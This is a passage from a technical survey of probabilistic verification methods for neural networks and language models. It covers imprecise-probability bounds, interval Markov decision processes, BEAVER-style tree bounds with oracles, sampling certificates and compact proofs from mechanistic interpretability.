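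To save computation, Zhang and Wiklicky also represent each cell by its centre point. In one example, this cuts the number of points to pass through a layer from 490,000 to 49. On the network $y = |x|$, cells of width 0.5 have centres at ±0.25 and ±0.75. None of these points gives an output above 0.85, so the estimated violation probability is 0. With cells of width 0.2, the estimate is 0.2. The true value is 0.15, and neither estimate comes with an error bound. An engineer who wanted a violation rate below 1% could mistake the estimate of 0 for proof that the network meets that requirement.

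The paper's largest experiment uses a handwritten-digit classifier with 887,530 parameters. The experiment divides each image into 16 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and makes every block completely dark or bright, which leaves $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible images. The paper reports that a bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to answer 3. Such results may help people explore what the network has learned, but very few real digits look like 16 uniform blocks. The paper gives neither run times nor error bounds.

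A companion paper, Zhang and Wiklicky's *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026), replaces the grid with smooth curves or with clusters. One example fits three bell-shaped curves to 13 data points and uses the inverse of the layer $2x + 1$ to push them through it. A ReLU has no inverse, because every negative input gives 0, so this formula covers only the linear steps. With clusters, one central point again represents many inputs. If $x$ had two clusters, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, the example network would seem to output 0.5 every time.

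### When the input distribution is a guess

A proof that the violation probability is at most $\delta$ depends on the distribution $D$, which is usually a guess. For ACAS Xu, the figure of 1.43% assumes that all inputs in the region are equally likely, so it measures a share of the region's volume. Real encounters between aircraft may not be evenly distributed. The census problems use a Bayesian network fitted to data, which is better founded but still describes the people in an old survey.

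A wrong guess about the distribution matters more when $\delta$ is small. If the true distribution and $D$ never differ by more than $\tau$ in the probability of any event, the true violation probability is at most $\delta + \tau$. An error of one percentage point hardly matters if $\delta$ is 20%, but it raises the bound from one in a million to about 1%.

The usual reply is to replace $D$ with a set of distributions and to prove bounds that hold for all of them. This is the approach of *imprecise probability*, and it has several ways to describe a set:

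- A *probability box*, or p-box, gives a lower and an upper limit for $F(t)$, the probability that $x$ is at most $t$, at every $t$.
- A *Dempster–Shafer structure* is a list of intervals with a probability attached to each. It leaves open how the probability is spread inside an interval.
- An *interval belief structure* also leaves the attached probabilities open, and gives each of them a lower and an upper limit.

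For the example network, these descriptions give the following bounds on the probability that $y$ exceeds 0.85:

| What the engineer knows about $x$ | Description | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly uniform | One distribution | 0.15 |
| $F(t)$ is within 0.02 of its uniform value at every $t$ | P-box | [0.11, 0.19] |
| Each cell of width 0.1 has probability 0.05 | Dempster–Shafer structure | [0.1, 0.2] |
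| Each such cell has a probability between 0.04 and 0.06 | Interval belief structure | [0.08, 0.24] |
| It lies between −1 and 1 | Interval | [0, 1] |

The last row is the worst-case analysis from the earlier sections. Imprecise probability therefore covers the whole range from a single distribution to no distribution. The engineer assumes less in each later row than in the first, but still assumes something.

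When a network has several inputs, it also matters how they depend on one another. Suppose 1% of a camera's images have glare and 1% show a wet road. If the two are independent, both occur in 0.01% of images. If glare occurs only on wet roads, both occur in 1% of images, a hundred times as often.

In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (June 2026), Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot warn that choosing one precise model can create false confidence. Their method allows for uncertainty about each input's distribution, which it describes by an interval belief structure, and about the dependence between inputs, which it describes by an *imprecise copula*.

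A *copula* is a function $C(u, v)$ that gives the probability that one variable falls in the lowest share $u$ of its distribution while another falls in the lowest share $v$ of its own. If the variables are independent, $C(0.5, 0.5)$ is 0.25, and if nothing is known about their dependence, it can be anything from 0 to 0.5. By Sklar's theorem, the variables' separate distributions and the copula together determine their joint distribution. An imprecise copula gives only lower and upper bounds on $C$.

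The method pushes both descriptions through the network layer by layer. It records which output cell each input cell lands in, so it keeps much of the dependence that the network creates, such as the link between $h_1$ and $h_2$. It loses some information at a ReLU because it must merge all the cells that touch or lie below zero.

On the example network with cells of width 0.1, the rules merge everything up to $h_2 = 0.1$ into a single cell, so for $x$ between 0.7 and 0.8 the enclosure of $y$ is [0.7, 0.9], which extends past 0.85. The final bounds are [0.1, 0.3], wider than the [0.1, 0.2] from adding up input cells directly.

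The bounds hold for every distribution that fits the description, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. With ten intervals per unit, a layer of 50 units needs a grid of $10^{50}$ points. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method, so there are no run times to report.

Methods that use simpler structures are more developed. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026) report in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* that an earlier p-box method gives guaranteed bounds for ReLU networks, but that these bounds are conservative, meaning wider than necessary. One cause also affects plain interval analysis, and the SIPTA talk proposes attaching the probabilities to zonotopes instead.

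| Abstraction | Result | Largest case reported |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic branch and bound | Guaranteed bounds for one distribution, in exact arithmetic | Seven inputs within an hour |
| P-boxes and Dempster–Shafer structures | Guaranteed bounds for a set of distributions | ReLU networks, with wide bounds |
| Interval belief structures with imprecise copulas | Guaranteed bounds for a set of distributions and dependences | None yet |
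| Grids | An estimate | 16 blocks, each dark or bright |
| Curves and clusters | An estimate | Examples with one or two inputs |

Someone still has to choose the set of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* (2023) searches for a set, together with a performance level that the system is likely to reach under any distribution in it. The paper states this guarantee only in expectation, so it is weaker than a bound that always holds.

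Using a set answers the objection well when the limit is a few percent, as it often is for fairness, but poorly for rare disasters. A p-box with a tolerance of 0.02 adds 0.02 to the upper bound on the probability that $x$ is extreme, however unlikely extreme values really are. About 4,600 independent samples are enough to justify that tolerance with 95% confidence, but a tolerance of one in a million would require nearly two trillion. For rare disasters, a worst-case proof over a generous range of inputs relies less on the data.

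### Systems that act over time

A controller's output at one moment affects its input at the next, so a bound on a single run of the network is not enough to determine the risk of a whole journey. An *interval Markov decision process* handles this by replacing the continuous range of situations with finitely many cells. For each action the controller can take in a cell, the model has a lower and an upper bound on the probability of moving to every other cell.

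Suppose $x$ is a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left, and the vehicle leaves the road when $|x|$ exceeds 1. The example network reads $x$ and outputs $y = |x|$, and the next position is

$$x' = \tfrac12 y + w,$$

where $w$ is a random disturbance, uniform on [−0.75, 0.75]. This is an odd controller, since it never steers to the left, but the numbers are easy. Call positions with $|x| \le 0.5$ the inner cell and the other positions on the road the outer cell.

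In the outer cell, the verifier can enclose $y$ in [0.5, 1], so the next position is between 0.25 and 0.5 plus the disturbance. The vehicle leaves the road if this sum is greater than 1. From the inner edge of the cell that is impossible, and from the outer edge it has probability 1/6. The same calculation gives the other entries:

| From | To the inner cell | To the outer cell | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
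| Inner cell | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Outer cell | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 to 1/6 |

The verifier bounds the risk by using the least favourable probabilities that the intervals allow. A vehicle in the inner cell can leave the road within two steps only through the outer cell, so the risk is at most 1/3 × 1/6, or 5.6%. For three steps, the bound is 11.1%.

The bound is sound because the true probabilities at every position lie within the intervals for that position's cell. It is loose because it treats every vehicle in the outer cell as being at the outer edge. For a vehicle that starts in the exact centre of the lane, the true two-step risk is 1.4%. Cutting each cell in half lowers the bound from 5.6% to 3.5%.

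Here the controller is fixed, so each cell has only one action. If an engineer is still choosing between controllers, the same calculation can find the action with the lowest worst-case risk in each cell. The number of cells limits the method, as it does for branch and bound. With ten cells per variable, a system with six variables has a million cells and up to a trillion possible transitions.

The distribution of the disturbance is also a guess, but the intervals can allow for error in that guess. If strong wind could raise the risk of leaving the road from the outer cell to 1/4, the engineer widens the last interval to [0, 1/4] and adjusts the others. If the inner cell's probabilities stay the same, the two-step bound rises to 8.3%.

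## Specifying language models as random text generators

A language model is another system whose output becomes part of its next input. It writes a response one *token* (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and reads all the text so far before producing each one. For the vehicle in its lane, the verifier had to group infinitely many positions into cells. Texts are already separate from one another, so a verifier can treat each one individually, although there are far too many to list.

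### The tree of possible responses

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Each such computation is called a *forward pass*. The software around the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. It stops when it draws a special token that ends the response or the response reaches a length limit.

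A verifier can use these probabilities as its whole description of the model. It then doesn't need the weights or hidden units, so it doesn't have to enclose any ReLU or softmax, and the description has the same form for a model with 4 billion parameters as for one with 70 billion. But the verifier can get information about a text only by running the model on it, so it cannot cover infinitely many inputs with one bound the way an enclosure can.

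The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. The root is the prompt with nothing after it, every branch adds a token, and every complete response is a leaf. The probability of a response $s = t_1 t_2 \dots t_n$ to a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities along its path:

$$\mu_p(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid p\, t_1 \dots t_{i-1}).$$

If "Yes" has probability 0.5 and the response then ends with probability 0.8, the response "Yes" has probability 0.4.

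The specification also needs a rule for which responses are acceptable. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule an *oracle*, a deterministic function that accepts or rejects a complete response. A word search, a program that looks for security holes in code and a trained classifier can all serve as oracles. The oracle plays the same role as the stop-sign detector, but the verifier only has to run it, so it can be too large or complicated for a solver to analyse. The property to verify is that the oracle accepts the response with at least a stated probability.

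### Bounds from part of the tree

With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, there are more than $10^{165}$ texts of 32 tokens, so no program can visit them all. But a small part of the tree may hold most of the probability. Suppose the prompt is "Are you a robot?" and the oracle rejects any response that contains the word "No". Four forward passes, one on the prompt and one on each of three possible first words, might give this:

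| Text so far | Probability | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes", complete | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | Accepted |
| "Yes," and more to come | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | Unresolved |
| "Correct", complete | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Accepted |
| "Correct," and more to come | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | Unresolved |
| "No", complete | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Rejected |
| "No," and more to come | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Unresolved |

The accepted responses have a total probability of 0.55, the rejected one has 0.15, and the remaining 0.30 is unresolved. As with undecided cells of numeric inputs, this gives bounds on the probability of acceptance: 0.55 if all the unresolved texts are rejected, and 0.85 if they are all accepted.

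The verifier can do slightly better, because a response that begins with "No" will contain that word whatever comes next. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, require that if a text is in the set of undesired responses, every continuation of it is too. When this *closure condition* holds, the verifier can reject "No" as soon as it appears. That saves one forward pass, raises the rejected probability to 0.20 and tightens the bounds to [0.55, 0.80].

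Many sensible rules break the condition. Suppose the oracle accepts a response that says "No" and then corrects itself. A verifier that stopped at "No" would count a probability of 0.20 as rejected, although up to 0.05 of that might belong to responses that end in a correction. The true probability of acceptance could then be as high as 0.85, above the verifier's upper bound of 0.80. For such an oracle, the verifier has to wait for complete responses.

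### BEAVER

BEAVER, a tool that Wadhwa and colleagues first described in December 2025 and have since revised, builds these trees for real language models. At each step, it takes the most probable unresolved text. If the text is a complete response, the oracle classifies it. Otherwise, one forward pass produces its continuations. BEAVER stops when no unresolved text has a probability above a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, or when its budget runs out. The bounds are valid in either case. To save memory, BEAVER drops very unlikely continuations but still counts their probability as unresolved.

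Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no verifier that expands one text per forward pass can reach a given tolerance $\varepsilon$ in fewer passes than BEAVER. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so every such verifier has to expand all the incomplete texts with probability above $\varepsilon$, and BEAVER expands only those.

This claim is weaker than it may sound, because the tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved text, not their total. In the paper's toy example, a model that writes shell commands, BEAVER reaches a tolerance of 0.08 after eight passes, but the bounds are still [0.58, 0.91]. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that this order narrows the bounds fastest. If one text has probability 0.3 and will run for another 30 tokens, while another has probability 0.2 and is about to end, expanding the second first settles more probability sooner.

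The experiments cover five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model completes a person's email address, and the oracle rejects any of 3,294 real addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ file, and the oracle applies 64 rules for spotting insecure lines.
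- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence, and the oracle rejects the result if a classifier called Detoxify gives any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

Each task has 300 prompts, and each prompt includes instructions meant to provoke a violation, so the results do not describe ordinary use. A prompt is *risky* if the probability of an acceptable response is below 0.9 and *safe* if it is at least 0.9. It stays *open* if the bounds allow both. Adding up the five models gives 1,500 verdicts per task:

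| Task | Longest response | Risky | Safe | Open | Risky, by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 768 | 641 | 91 | 769 |
| Insecure code | 32 tokens | 592 | 214 | 694 | 485 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 969 | 218 | 313 | About 127 |

The sampling method in the last column draws complete responses at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses drawn, within the same limit on forward passes. The paper's main reported result is that BEAVER certifies up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky, but this figure comes only from the toxicity results. On insecure code the ratio is 1.2. On privacy the two methods agree almost perfectly, although sampling needs 13 times as many passes.

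The closure condition probably explains much of the difference. A toxic opening can continue in very many ways, each with a tiny probability. BEAVER rejects the opening and all its continuations together, while the sampler subtracts only the responses it has drawn. For privacy, a few addresses have most of the probability, so a sampler soon draws them. The condition holds by definition for the toxicity oracle, which checks every beginning of the response. Wadhwa and colleagues assume that it also holds for the code rules.

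Nearly half of the verdicts on insecure code are open, and narrowing the bounds is expensive. For the smallest model on that task, these are the averages per prompt:

| Tolerance | Forward passes | Width of the bounds | Open prompts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.39 | 176 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.25 | 143 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.15 | 99 |

These responses are at most 32 tokens long, a line or two of code. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search grows rapidly for longer responses.

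A specification also has to fix how the software draws tokens. The main results use the model's unmodified probabilities. Under *greedy decoding*, the software always takes the most probable token, so only one response is possible and no prompt is left undecided. The same small model is then risky on 85 code prompts and safe on 215, whereas with unmodified probabilities BEAVER could classify only 53 as safe.

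Rounding matters here too, because the software that serves the model returns slightly different probabilities from run to run. Two identical runs of BEAVER gave different results on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

### Bounds that can only show danger

The method that Nazeri and colleagues published in July 2026 computes only a lower bound on the probability of a violation. Any part of the tree is enough to compute one, because every rejected text in it is one the model can write and separate branches never overlap. The probabilities of the rejected texts therefore add up to no more than the true probability of a violation. How the program searches the tree affects how high the bound gets, but not whether it is valid.

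The method is meant for violations that sampling almost never finds. In one experiment with a small Llama model and a budget of 1,000 tokens, none of the sampled responses was a violation, so sampling gave a lower bound of zero. The tree gave a lower bound of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$, so if ten million people sent that prompt, we would expect at least four violations. Some of the other bounds are as low as $10^{-34}$ and establish little more than that a violation is possible.

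A lower bound of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ on the probability of a violation is compatible with a true probability of 50%, and a lower bound of zero is correct for every model, so a small lower bound does not show that the risk is small. A method like this can refute the claim that a model never violates the specification, but it cannot support the claim that violations are rare, because that requires an upper bound, which has to account for all the text the search did not reach.

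Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity with one of the Gemma models, the method certified 20 prompts as risky, while BEAVER certified 47. The method can never certify a prompt as safe. The comparison is a little unfair because it tests whether violations exceed 10%, and the method was designed for much rarer violations.

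### Properties of a text as it unfolds

Model checkers for random systems use *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) to express the probability that something eventually happens ($F$) or always holds ($G$). *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, September 2025) applies PCTL to language models. The paper treats text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random from state to state, with one state for each text. A separate program assigns each text a number, such as a score for how male or female its wording is. The query $P(F\ \text{gender} > 0)$ then gives the probability that the text leans male at some point.

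The chain is kept small by following only the most probable tokens at each step, until they reach a total probability $\alpha$ or number $k$. The remaining probability goes to a dead end. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$, Mistral-7B continued "The player won because" with text that leaned male with probability 3.65% and female with probability 0.30%. The chain for the male query had 255,085 states and took over 13 hours to build and check, for five tokens of text. Most of the other queries covered four or five tokens, and the longest covered ten.

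These results are exact for the shortened process but not for the model. If each of five steps keeps 80% of the probability, only about a third is left at the end, so an event with a reported probability of 0 could have a true probability as high as 0.67. In a September 2026 follow-up, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb prove that the true probability lies between the model checker's result and that result plus the discarded probability, which is the same interval that BEAVER computes. They warn that a result of zero for a violation does not show that violations are absent.

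They tested it on a small model that plans how to manufacture a part, and checked whether each plan shapes the part before cutting it and cuts it before finishing it. With greedy decoding, one version of the model produced the right plan for every test part. It still assigned more than 9% of its probability to plans that greedy decoding never selects, so a system that samples from the model would sometimes follow them.

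An oracle can check anything that "eventually" and "always" express about a single response. PCTL can also put one probability inside another, as in "at every point, the chance of eventually reaching a correction is at least 0.9". No oracle can check that from one response, because it depends on what the model might have written instead. Neither paper's queries nest probabilities this way.

### Why a bound stops at its prompt

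All of these bounds apply only to the tree for one prompt. Changing a single word of the prompt can change the probabilities at every step, and the method does not limit by how much. For a network with numeric inputs, a Lipschitz bound could extend a guarantee from one input to nearby inputs, but a verifier that does not use the weights cannot compute such a bound.

Gross and colleagues measured the effect by replacing "player" in their prompt with near-synonyms. "Athlete" and "champ" led to much higher probabilities of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock" did. Someone who verified only the "contestant" version would have learned little about the others.

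Verifying every prompt is possible when there are few of them. The manufacturing model takes a description with six features, which allows only 7,840 parts, and Spieker and colleagues checked up to 6,586 of them one by one. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has more than $10^{51}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens, so any claim about its prompts in general has to come from a sample.

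### Certificates from samples

A sampling certificate needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it also works for models that are available only over the internet. The certifier draws $n$ independent responses and counts the number $x$ that the oracle rejects. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* then gives a lower limit $p_L$ and an upper limit $p_U$ for the true violation rate, which solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^k (1-p_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_U^k (1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

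The first equation finds the rate at which seeing $x$ or more violations would be a rare accident, and the second does the same for $x$ or fewer. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the cut-off in the Markov chain.)

When $x = 0$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $1 - (\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. With no violations in 1,000 samples and 99% confidence, the upper limit is $1 - 0.005^{1/1000}$, or about 0.53%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no violations in 1,000 samples would be less than 0.5%. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 5.3 million samples with no violations.

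An engineer who can accept 99% confidence would need BEAVER's proofs less often than the factor of 7.6 suggests. A budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough to sample at least 78 responses of up to 32 tokens. If 30 of the 78 were toxic, the Clopper–Pearson interval would put the violation rate above 20% with 99% confidence, and almost anybody would call the prompt risky. Wadhwa and colleagues' comparison doesn't let the sampler use such an interval, because its results have to be certain.

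Sampling can also cover many prompts at once if someone specifies the prompts and the probability of each. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain et al., 2025) presents a programming language for writing these specifications. The engineer defines a graph, for example one that links related questions, and a random path through it becomes a conversation. Lumos samples such prompts independently, runs the model on them, and computes the interval. In one test on driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, the vision-language model Qwen-VL gave a safe response at most 10% of the time.

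The certifier can also combine the two approaches by sampling prompts, running BEAVER on each, and applying the Clopper–Pearson interval to the number of risky prompts. Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER inside Lumos and reported, with 95% confidence, that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts.

### Three percentages in one claim

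Wadhwa and colleagues obtain a similar result for the model Gemma-3-12B. With 95% confidence, it has more than a 10% chance of revealing an Enron address on at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution. Each percentage refers to a different source of chance:

| Figure | What varies | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | The prompt | The share of prompts that are risky |
| 10% | The sampled tokens | How often the model would violate the rule if it answered one risky prompt many times |
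| 95% | The certifier's sample | How often this procedure would give a true statement if someone repeated it with new prompts |

A certificate based on one response to each new prompt combines the randomness in the prompts and the tokens into a single violation rate. A rate of 1% could then mean that every prompt fails once in a hundred tries, or that one prompt in a hundred always fails. An attacker would much prefer the second case, because a prompt that always fails is worth finding and sharing. Drawing more responses to the same prompts doesn't help, because a thousand responses to each of ten prompts are still a sample of only ten prompts.

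The confidence level does not measure how safe the model is. An evaluator can raise it from 95% to 99% without changing the model, by accepting a wider interval or drawing more samples.

The share of prompts depends on the distribution. All 10,000 prompts in the privacy distribution come from combinations of 50 requests, one persona and 20 extra sentences. The 42% figure describes that collection, and real attackers do not draw their prompts from it.

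Reasoning models add another random step by writing a chain of thought before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten code prompts and ran BEAVER on the answer that follows each chain. With one of the two models, nine of the ten prompts were risky after some chains and safe after others. A bound computed for a single chain therefore does not apply to the prompt as a whole.

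### When the oracle is wrong

The oracle for "Are you a robot?" rejects "No, I'm a language model", which is a perfectly good answer, and accepts "Nope". As with the stop-sign detector, the proof covers only what the oracle checks, which here is whether the response avoids one particular word. Let $m$ be the probability that the model writes an unacceptable response that the oracle accepts, and let $a$ be the probability of the opposite mistake. Then

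$$P(\text{acceptable}) = P(\text{accepted}) - m + a.$$

If BEAVER proves that the oracle accepts at least 95% of responses, and $m$ is at most 3%, then at least 92% of responses are acceptable. But $m$ depends on what this model writes in reply to this prompt. A classifier that is right 99% of the time on a benchmark might still miss every violation here, for instance because the prompt elicits slang that wasn't in the classifier's training data.

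The oracles in these experiments vary widely in quality. In most of Nazeri and colleagues' tests, the oracle is a list of three banned terms, so even a refusal that mentions one of them counts as harmful. For toxicity, the result depends on the classifier's threshold. In earlier runs by Wadhwa and colleagues, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of prompts counted as risky for one Llama model from 243 to 201 out of 318.

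Wadhwa and colleagues reply that ordinary benchmarks rely on the same oracles, so if the oracles are unreliable, all benchmarking is too. That is fair, and a proof that relies on a poor oracle is no worse than a test score that does. But people are likely to trust a "certified" model more than one with a good score. The problem gets worse if developers also train the model to satisfy the oracle, because the remaining violations will tend to be ones the oracle misses.

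One practical check is to read the responses the oracle accepted, starting with the most probable, since the tree lists each one with its probability. In the small example, reading "Yes" and "Correct" covers 0.55 of the probability. For a prompt with thousands of likely wordings, reading two responses would cover very little.

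## Proofs built on an interpretation of the network

BEAVER analyzes a language model only by running it, so each of its bounds applies to a single prompt. Some researchers instead try to explain how a network does its task, then use that explanation to shorten a proof. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look for such explanations by reverse-engineering trained weights into steps a person can follow.

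In the example network, anyone who notices that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never active together can bound $y$ by checking two cases. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a general method. (Jason Gross, who led the work, is not the Gross of the PCTL papers.) Their theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\bigl[f(l, M(t))\bigr] \ge b,$$

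where $t$ is an input, $l$ the right answer, and $f$ a score, for instance 1 if the model $M$ answers correctly and 0 if it does not. A proof consists of a program $C$ that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true average, whatever the weights are. Running $C$ on a particular model then proves the bound $b = C(M)$. The argument is short compared with the weights, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the arithmetic that $C$ performs.

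A *compact proof* uses an interpretation of the network to get a useful bound with much less arithmetic than running the model on every input, which gives the exact average but takes far too long for most models. A program that always returns 0 also gives a valid proof and needs no arithmetic, but it gives no information about the model.

### The largest of four numbers

The test case was a small transformer that reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has one attention step and no ReLUs. The roughly 16.8 million possible lists are few enough to check by brute force, which gives the exact accuracy and shows how much of it the shorter proofs fail to establish. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. The study covers four values of $K$, the length of the list, and includes 604 models beyond these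 151.

All the models work in much the same way. The attention step gives each number a weight, and adding 1 to a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The copying step then raises each number's score in proportion to its weight. In the list 40, 39, 12, 5, the number 40 gets about 77% of the weight and 39 gets nearly all the rest. Even in 40, 39, 39, 39, the largest number gets about 53%. The copying step is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 contains nothing larger than 6.

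The *cubic* proof needs only a small part of this interpretation. In the list 40, 12, 25, 7, the 7 has a special role because the model computes its answer at the last position. Each number in the list adds some amount, positive or negative, to the lead of "40" over a wrong answer. If order doesn't matter, the total for this list is halfway between the totals for 40, 12, 12, 7 and 40, 25, 25, 7. Softmax divides each total by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign, so a model that gets both of these lists right must also get the original list right. The program only has to check lists with at most three distinct numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order for each.

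*Sub-cubic* proofs use more of the interpretation. Small numbers get little weight, so the program can assume the worst about all numbers well below the largest, without trying each one. Some versions also simplify the 64 by 64 table of attention scores to the single pattern "larger numbers get more attention", which is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern in the table. The average results over the 151 models were:

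| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, without the "mean+diff" trick | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the arithmetic by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Simplifying the attention table doesn't reduce the arithmetic at this size, although it would for a large enough vocabulary. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof.

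The trick in the last row doubles the bound. For example, suppose a margin is the sum of two parts that both depend on a number $y$. When $y = 0$, the first part is 0 and the second is 0 or 1. When $y = 1$, the first part is 10 and the second is −10 or −9. The sum is never below 0, but adding the two parts' separate minimums gives a bound of −10, because the first minimum occurs at $y = 0$ and the second at $y = 1$. The trick moves the second part's average for each $y$, which is 0.5 at $y = 0$ and −9.5 at $y = 1$, into the first part. The first part is then always 0.5, what remains of the second is at least −0.5, and the bound is 0. Using the trick well requires knowing which part varies with $y$, and the interpretation provides that.

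The bound can also be used to judge the explanation. Among the 151 models, those with an attention table closer to the single pattern tended to get tighter bounds from proofs that assume that pattern. The trend was moderate. Even for the strategy where it was clearest, the pattern's strength accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

This task has a complete definition, and its inputs follow a known distribution, so the specification was easy to write. For a language model, $f$ could measure how well the model predicts the next word. A compact proof would then show that the model predicts text well, but not that its answers are acceptable.

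### Structureless errors

The attention table is a product of four matrices. Simplifying each matrix separately, without multiplying them out, would take less arithmetic. Gross and colleagues tried this, and the bound became trivial. The parts dropped from each matrix were small, but the worst-case error from combining them was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

They call such leftovers *structureless* because they look like noise and have no known explanation. Suppose each leftover is a 32 by 32 matrix whose entries are 0.1 or −0.1 in no particular pattern, and the input consists of 32 numbers of size 1. Each output is a sum of 32 terms of size 0.1. If all the terms have the same sign, the output has size 3.2, but with random signs its typical size is only about 0.57. After four such matrices, the typical size is about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs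 must allow for the worst case of $3.2^4$, or about 105.

Multiplying out the matrices would show that the errors cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that computation. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, better interpretations will not remove the problem, and it will be worse in deeper networks.

*BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula that makes the effect of depth explicit. Suppose someone replaces each block $i$ of a transformer with a simpler version whose error is at most $\varepsilon_i$, and each block has Lipschitz bound $L_i$. The error of the whole replacement is then at most

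$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

If each of 12 blocks has an error of 0.01, the total is 0.12 when every Lipschitz bound is 1, but about 41 when every bound is 2.

### Comparing and automating explanations

Compact proofs have already helped to settle a disagreement. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts how two research groups published contradictory explanations of networks trained on the same algebraic task. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes another explanation and converts both it and earlier ones into proofs that bound the networks' accuracy. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the new explanation gave bounds close to the true accuracy, and the paper concludes that the earlier explanations do not fully explain the networks' behaviour. When the bounds are loose, though, we can't tell whether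 the explanation is wrong or only incomplete.

A person had to write each of these proofs for one kind of model and one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a *crosscoder*, a network that summarises the activity of many layers as one sparse list of features and reconstructs every layer from that list. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the reconstruction error at layer $l$, then

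$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz bound and $\tau_l$ is the error the crosscoder makes in going from one layer to the next.

Part of $\tau_l$ comes from interactions between features. If one feature adds 2 to the input of a ReLU and another subtracts 3, the ReLU outputs 2 for the first alone, 0 for the second alone, and 0 for both together. A proof that treats the features separately and sums the results is therefore off by 2.

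The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of a hidden unit's input on average. Training with a penalty on interactions raised this to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. The bounds are informative for a single layer but still vacuous for the whole model, meaning they prove nothing useful about it. So two years after the first compact proofs, nobody has extended them to a complete language model, even a small one.

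A less ambitious goal is to prove a statement about part of a model near one input. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds a transformer's attention weights over a small neighbourhood of an input. These bounds can certify, for example, that the same tokens receive the most attention throughout the neighbourhood.

### Estimates that presume independence

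In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalising a kind of educated guess to use instead of proof. A *heuristic estimator* takes a quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best estimate. It presumes that two terms are independent unless an argument connects them. For the four noisy matrices, it would estimate an error of about 0.1, whereas a proof has to allow for 105.

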